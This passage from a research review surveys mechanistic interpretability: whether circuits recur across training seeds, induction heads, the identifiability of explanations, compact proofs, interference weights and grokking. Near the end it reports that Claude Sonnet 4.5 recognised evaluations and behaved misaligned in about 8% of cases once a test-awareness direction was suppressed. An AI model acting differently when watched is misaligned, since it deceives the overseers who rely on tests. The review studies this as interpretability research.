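They also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had little effect. This would mean that about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, which is difficult to reconcile with inneratom-ai's finding that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs more than a third of its neurons for each token.

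### When attention heads form, and where

Trott considers induction heads a promising case for generalisation because they correspond across models in several of the five respects that the paper proposes. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so that after "a b c a b" the model predicts "c". It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head looks one token back from each position and records what it finds there. The position of "c" now carries the information "preceded by b".
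2. At the second "b", the induction head looks for a position marked "preceded by b". It finds "c" and copies it to the output.

Induction heads perform the same function in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, depend on the same kind of earlier attention head, and tend to be at similar relative depths.

Trott tested the simpler partner, which the paper calls a 1-back head, in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Trott ran each model on ten English stories at 16 points in its training, scored each head by the average share of a token's attention that went to the token just before it, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

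The timing was very consistent. Strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and a single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variance. Larger models acquired it slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. The curves of two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate highly. Only a few checkpoints came after step 1,000, so the test could also have missed later differences.

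Position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers. The positional results changed when Trott used a different measure of 1-back attention, but the timing results did not.

Trott did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. A head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything useful, so the study shows that the heads share an attention pattern but not whether they share a function.

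In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all of a model's attention heads across training seeds. They trained 26 small transformer designs, using 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each design with twelve. They compared each head's attention pattern on 100 prompts with the patterns of all the heads in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers generally matched worst in the deeper designs, and longer prompts made the matches worse.

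Part of this variation came from the training method. In the deeper models, heads matched better across seeds when Bali and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the rest of each update, though performance hardly changed. They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which suggests that different sets of heads can jointly supply similar information. However, they measured the residual stream with a different similarity score, so the scores are not directly comparable.

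### The same circuit in different places

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting weights determine where induction heads form. They trained a model with 127 million weights and 144 attention heads on English three times. The layers started from the same weights each time, but the embeddings, tokenizer and order of the text differed. They then repeated the experiment with layers first trained on other material. Overlap in the table is the number of induction heads that two runs share, divided by the number found in either run.

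| Earlier training of the layers | Overlap between runs | Correlation of all heads' induction scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sequences of brackets | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Sequences of parts of speech | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Identical random weights in the layers did not fix the position of the induction heads. Once formed, the heads stayed in place through the next stage of training. The layers trained on brackets had no induction heads to pass on. The heads' stability agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's position remains a useful guide after fine-tuning.

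Fittschen and colleagues also built an induction circuit by hand and placed it in an otherwise random model. They set it using a few measurements from the model pretrained on English, without copying any of its weights. After 30 million words of training, this model reached a perplexity of 70.5 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 70.9 for the model that started with the pretrained layers and 88.4 for one that started from random weights. The exact weights therefore did not matter as long as the circuit did the same job. This is stronger evidence for a portable algorithm than similar attention patterns are, because the researchers installed the algorithm and measured the benefit.

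Seeds can also affect which of several possible circuits forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so there are three possible pairs. Which pair formed the circuit depended on the initial strengths of all the parts, including some outside that pair, because strengthening one rival could suppress another. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a model trained from one extra seed reached comparable accuracy with a "qualitatively different circuit", with the specialised attention in the first layer rather than the second.

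Heads can even change roles within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In one of their tasks, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The Pythia models solve it in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
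2. Other heads use this information to steer later attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

In Pythia-160M, one attention head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm passed through the expected kinds of head. The shares stayed stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The algorithm therefore seems to have stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed, although other mechanisms could contribute to the remaining share.

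The circuit was also similar in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, except that the smallest had no heads specialised in detecting duplicate tokens. This is indirect evidence about seeds, since models of different sizes cannot start from the same weights, but the study did not compare models of the same size trained from different seeds. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models of about a billion weights with different architectures and finds that even the type of attention pattern that produces the answer in this task differs between them. The agreement among Pythia models may therefore depend on their common design and training.

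### Several explanations of one network

To show that two networks trained from different seeds learned different algorithms, researchers need a method that gives a single answer for each network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable.

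Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logical steps in more than one way. One method calculates "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", and answers 1 if only the first is true. Another calculates "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", and answers 1 if either is true.

| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* but not *b* | *b* but not *a* | XOR |
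|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies for finding an explanation.

- Starting with the circuit, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination. They found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical step consistent with its activity, and found an average of 536 interpretations per subnetwork.
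- Starting with the algorithm, they took two candidate methods and searched for neurons that could carry each intermediate result. They tested each match by patching. Both methods passed perfectly, with 159 successful matches between them.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when inputs *a* and *b* are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes "*a* or *b*" if any activity above 0.5 counts as "true", and "*a* and *b*" if the cutoff is 1.5. The other neurons may rule out one of these interpretations, but often both remain possible.

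The median number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Increasing the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five raised it from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

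These figures greatly overstate the number of different algorithms, because the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. A subnetwork that can compute XOR by itself is also not necessarily the part that the whole network uses. And XOR has only four possible inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition has 12,769. But the main problem is still that two different algorithms passed the same causal test in the same network.

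This makes it harder to count algorithms across seeds. If researchers find the first XOR method in one network and the second in another, the two networks could still be identical inside, because both methods might pass the tests in each. Finding the same method in both would not prove that they work alike either. A fair comparison has to test every candidate method on every network, as Zhong and colleagues did when they fitted both the Clock and Pizza formulas to their networks.

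A comparison between seeds also has to measure how much the analysis varies when the network stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the input data or the analysis settings can produce vastly different circuits for one model. A difference between the circuits found for two seeds is weak evidence that the networks work differently unless it is larger than this variation within a single network.

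A single model may also use several mechanisms for what researchers treat as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for a separate circuit for each variant of a task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In some pairs, neither circuit worked for the other variant, although this never happened with the arithmetic variants.

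Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control a network. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more for the claim that two networks use different algorithms, because that claim is about what happens inside them.

### Why there are so few comparisons

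Most of the seed comparisons above involve models with at most 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The main reason is that pretraining is expensive and each new seed requires a full run. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million because of limited computing power, and Bali and colleagues also cite their budget. Another team had trained ten versions of Llama-2-7B from different seeds, but had not released them when *PolyPythias* appeared in 2025.

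As a rule of thumb, the computation needed for training is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By this rule, training one seed of a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 8,500 times as much computation as training one seed of Pythia-410M. By contrast, Fittschen and colleagues could train their model on 100 million words in about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor.

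Researchers therefore often reuse the same few collections. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses the nine extra seeds of Pythia-14M to study how attention heads handle ambiguous words, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) still relies on the ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because most of them exist for particular research or commercial purposes.

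There is even less evidence for arithmetic. None of these seed comparisons covered the mechanisms of addition, and the public models may be too small to add well. GPT-2-XL has almost four times as many weights as the largest of them, and it added reliably only after extra training. Fu and colleagues found that the seed can determine whether a network learns three-digit addition, but those networks were trained only on sums. A feasible next step would be to give all ten seeds of Pythia-410M the same extra training on sums, and then compare the periods of their waves and the phases of their neurons.

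## How completely are small models understood, and do the methods work on large ones?

To compare mechanisms across networks, researchers need to understand at least one network well. The obvious candidate is Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, but their explanation has gaps, and other researchers dispute parts of it. Whether the network counts as understood depends on how much an explanation has to cover.

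### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure how completely a network is understood. Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove that it is accurate with much less computation, so a good explanation gives a short proof of high accuracy. Wu and colleagues used this test on group tasks, and Yip and colleagues followed the same idea in setting limits on the error of their integration account.

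Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no feed-forward layer and about 8,300 weights (calculated from its dimensions). Their average accuracy was 99.92%, and they all worked in the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. For 49, 49, 49 and 50, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s combined.

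The researchers turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths. One proof relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the network's output more than the worst of them would if it replaced the others. That proof therefore only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

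| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is a clear success, since it needs about four million times less computation than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. The same procedure works for every seed. But a proof that relies more heavily on the explanation leaves about 30% of the inputs without a guarantee, even though the explanation sounds complete.

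The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. If a calculation contains 100 errors of size 1 with random signs, their total is typically about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 100. When the researchers simplified each matrix that determines attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. A weak guarantee is therefore not evidence that an explanation is false, since it may only mean that nobody can briefly explain why the errors cancel.

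### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, now uses a standard that does not require worst-case proofs. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) introduced a collection of the centre's test networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they failed to understand one with 432 weights as fully.

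Both networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of values called the hidden state. The smallest version handles two numbers with ten weights, and Hilton gives a set of weights that solves the task perfectly. Its hidden state has two values, *u* and *v*.

1. After reading the first number, *x*, the network sets *u* = ReLU(*x*) and *v* = ReLU(−*x*), so *u* − *v* = *x*.
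2. After reading the second number, *y*, it replaces them with ReLU(*y* − *u* + *v*) and ReLU(*u* − *v* − *y*). These equal ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*).
3. The score for the first position is *u* − *v*, and the score for the second is *v* − *u*.

For 3 followed by 5, the hidden state is (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

A trained network of this size does almost the same thing, but its weights are slightly off, so it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. These errors occur when the numbers are nearly equal. Hilton calculated the error rate from the weights with a handful of operations. Measuring it as precisely by running the network would take tens of thousands of random pairs.

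Hilton uses "explanation" to mean a calculation of this kind, which derives a network's performance from its structure instead of from examples. The easier test of its quality is whether the calculation is at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same amount of computation. The harder test, surprise accounting, adds up the remaining coincidences in bits. A fact with a one-in-eight chance of being true counts as three bits, whether the explanation relies on it or leaves it unexplained. The network is fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits that training needed to select it. For the ten-weight network, the total was about 40 bits, which Hilton considers plausibly low enough.

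The 432-weight network has 16 hidden values, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Hilton's team worked out what several of its neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest with one recent number left out. This was enough to build a network by hand with 22 hidden values and 99% accuracy, but not to calculate the original's accuracy. Running the original on 1,000 random sequences would give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to match random testing by reasoning from the weights.

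By this standard, modular addition is not solved either, even though researchers can describe most of what its networks do. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 500 times as many weights as the 432-weight network that Hilton's team could not fully explain, but its neurons repeat a few calculations at different phases, a symmetry the smaller network lacks. Modular addition may have led researchers to think that small networks in general are easier to understand than they are.

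### What makes arithmetic networks easier to study

Researchers can run a modular-addition network on every possible input, but the number of possible inputs grows quickly with their length. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers because they could not feasibly check every input at longer lengths. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, so any claim about all of a language model's inputs has to rest on an explanation of how the model works.

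Most toy networks also learn only one task. A second task does not necessarily disrupt them. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks trained on both addition and multiplication grokked the two tasks at nearly the same time. But a network trained on two tasks still has little it can reuse from one task in the other, whereas Llama could apply ordinary addition to months.

Researchers also choose training settings that produce clean general solutions, and weight decay has a large effect. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of about 12,000 weights to add modulo 10. The table compares its results with those of the two-task networks.

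| Weight decay | Steps until two-task networks grokked addition | Share of 12,000-weight networks that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 20% |
| 0.01 | not tested | 27% |
| 0.1 | about 98,000 | 90% |
| 1.0 | about 13,000 | 0% |

The strongest setting was the fastest for one kind of network but prevented the other from learning at all. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found that doubling the best weight decay stopped a feed-forward network from even memorising its training examples. The best value for a transformer was 5,000 times larger, which the study attributes mainly to the transformer's different optimizer.

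Weight decay is not necessary for grokking, since a fifth of the 12,000-weight networks grokked without it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout training, but in at least one of its experiments the network was learning to imitate another that had already grokked. How strongly training favours a clean solution therefore depends on settings that researchers tuned for small networks and single tables.

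### Connections that do nothing useful

Unlike arithmetic networks, which need few features and have plenty of room for them, language models have to fit many features into limited space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows how this affects attempts to read their weights. The three Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights on English text and code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the vectors of unrelated tokens have to overlap, as in superposition.

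To read the network, the researchers multiplied its matrices together to find the strength of each direct connection, such as the one from an input token to an output token. They call these strengths virtual weights. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest virtual weight from "IN" instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection is an interference weight, a by-product of fitting many connections into a narrow stream. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, but someone reading the weights would mistake it for an important part of the mechanism.

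Turner and colleagues therefore measured each connection's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when they remove it. In the list for "IN", sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down and "E" up to second place. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3.

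The remaining description is still much larger than the network itself. Writing out every connection separately turns 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual ones. Keeping only the most effective 15% raises the loss by 0.07 and leaves about 50 million, 17 times as many as the original network has. About half of the virtual weights in a random sample had a helpful effect on average, so a better filter would not shorten the list much. Turner and colleagues think researchers need a better set of features for describing the model.

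The study also shows how much harder the work is when an input has no single right answer. A component in a modular addition model helps if it raises the score of the correct sum, but a single connection in a text model usually helps on some tokens and harms on others. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate the average helpfulness of 1,111 sampled connections, and some estimates were still too uncertain to show whether the connection helped or harmed overall.

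Interference may also matter for safety. Anthropic had earlier described interference weights as essentially noise, but mentioned a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If the hypothesis is correct, a description of a model that leaves out these weights would also leave out some of the model's weaknesses.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The resulting circuits were much simpler, but the models were less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, although keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in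 which some of the small, interpretable circuits did not match what the model computed.

### A circuit found in large models first

Patching works on much larger models, and it needs neither a full list of inputs nor readable weights. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) used patching to study a task that no modular-addition network could do. The researchers gave six language models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. All six could learn from the examples to answer 7, and the best were almost always right after eight examples.

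In Gemma-2, which has 9 billion weights, they traced the extra step to three groups of attention heads.

1. At each example's answer, heads that look back one token register that the answer differs from the one the model expected.
2. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this information and adds one to the answer.
3. Heads in the last two layers appear to combine the result with other information.

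The first two groups resemble an induction circuit, except that they carry over an operation instead of a token. Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six heads in the second group with their output on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model answered every one as an ordinary sum. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Each head supplies only part of the operation. For example, one head favours the next number up, while another suppresses the next number down.

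The researchers found the same groups in two Llama models and, less clearly, in Mistral. This is good evidence that a mechanism can recur across large models even when no toy model predicted it. A toy version would first have to learn both ordinary addition and how to follow examples in its input, so it would be very different from a network trained on one table. However, the circuit explains only how Gemma-2 adds the extra one, not how it gets from 3 + 3 to 6.

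### Does grokking occur in language models?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, reported grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. They found it even though a language model sees most of its training text only once, which makes a long period of memorisation seem unlikely. They concluded that grokking was "local", with different groups of data going through it at different times, unlike the toy pattern, in which the whole network memorises first and generalises much later.

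They called a training passage memorised once the model's loss on it became and stayed low. They measured generalisation with benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, after light fine-tuning. They then grouped passages by when the model memorised them, grouped questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and matched similar groups. In each pair they show, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the passages had levelled off.

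The jumps are weaker evidence than they look. If researchers select questions because the model began to get them right at a certain step, accuracy on those questions has to rise at that step. "Memorised" also means something different here, since the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it, which would count as generalisation in a toy model. The study also found that the model sends different passages through increasingly similar sequences of experts, even after the loss on them has settled. This similarity tracked benchmark accuracy closely, but with only ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training would track each other closely.

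In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise Li, Fan and Zhou for relying on fine-tuning and for having no separate validation data. Muckatira's team tests models on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The team separates pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared in the training text from the rest.

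Of 67 kinds of grammar in a collection, only six were suitable for the test. For five of them, models with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps before they did on the unfamiliar ones. The sixth showed no delay. Random divisions of the same pairs did not produce such delays. However, familiar phrases probably also contain more common words, and this check doesn't rule out that as the explanation.

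A delay of a few hundred steps is also much shorter than the nearly one million steps in Power and colleagues' best-known run. The evidence so far supports a short lag in language models between getting familiar cases right and getting unfamiliar ones right, but not a long period of pure memorisation. Fu and colleagues' finding that number features grow smoothly during training on text also supports this conclusion.

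A smooth overall loss can hide many sudden changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn skills in separate chunks, starting with the ones they use most. If some skills are much more common than others, the separate improvements add up to a smooth curve. Muckatira and colleagues found that different kinds of grammar improved at different times while the training loss fell smoothly. Researchers looking for abrupt learning therefore have to track each ability separately.

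### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Chughtai and Engels, who had worked on the studies of modular addition, groups and weekday circles, co-wrote the essay, according to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025).

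The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition and self-repair, in which a model compensates for a damaged part, making ablations hard to interpret. It now prefers problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and checks its progress with measurable tasks on current models.

Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know how the model recognised tests, and it worked better than sparse autoencoder features.

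In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who also led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that the field is finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what a network is actually doing. One respondent to Gao's essay objects that no person could hold in mind all the detail a large model contains. By contrast, a respondent to the DeepMind essay points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved little if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years.

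The value of toy models depends on the approach. DeepMind's team asks whether success on a task would be evidence of progress towards safer advanced AI. A complete account of modular addition is weak evidence of this unless the method behind it also works elsewhere. Hilton thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. A method that can't fully explain a few hundred weights is unlikely to explain billions.

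Hilton's failure with 432 weights is strong evidence that full understanding of large models is a long way off, which supports DeepMind's decision for work that has to produce results soon. Partial explanations can still be useful, since they were enough to change the behaviour of Gemma-2 and Claude. Full understanding may also still be possible, because Hilton's team analysed its networks largely by hand and is now looking for an automatic method. Testing such a method on the 432-weight network first would take little effort.
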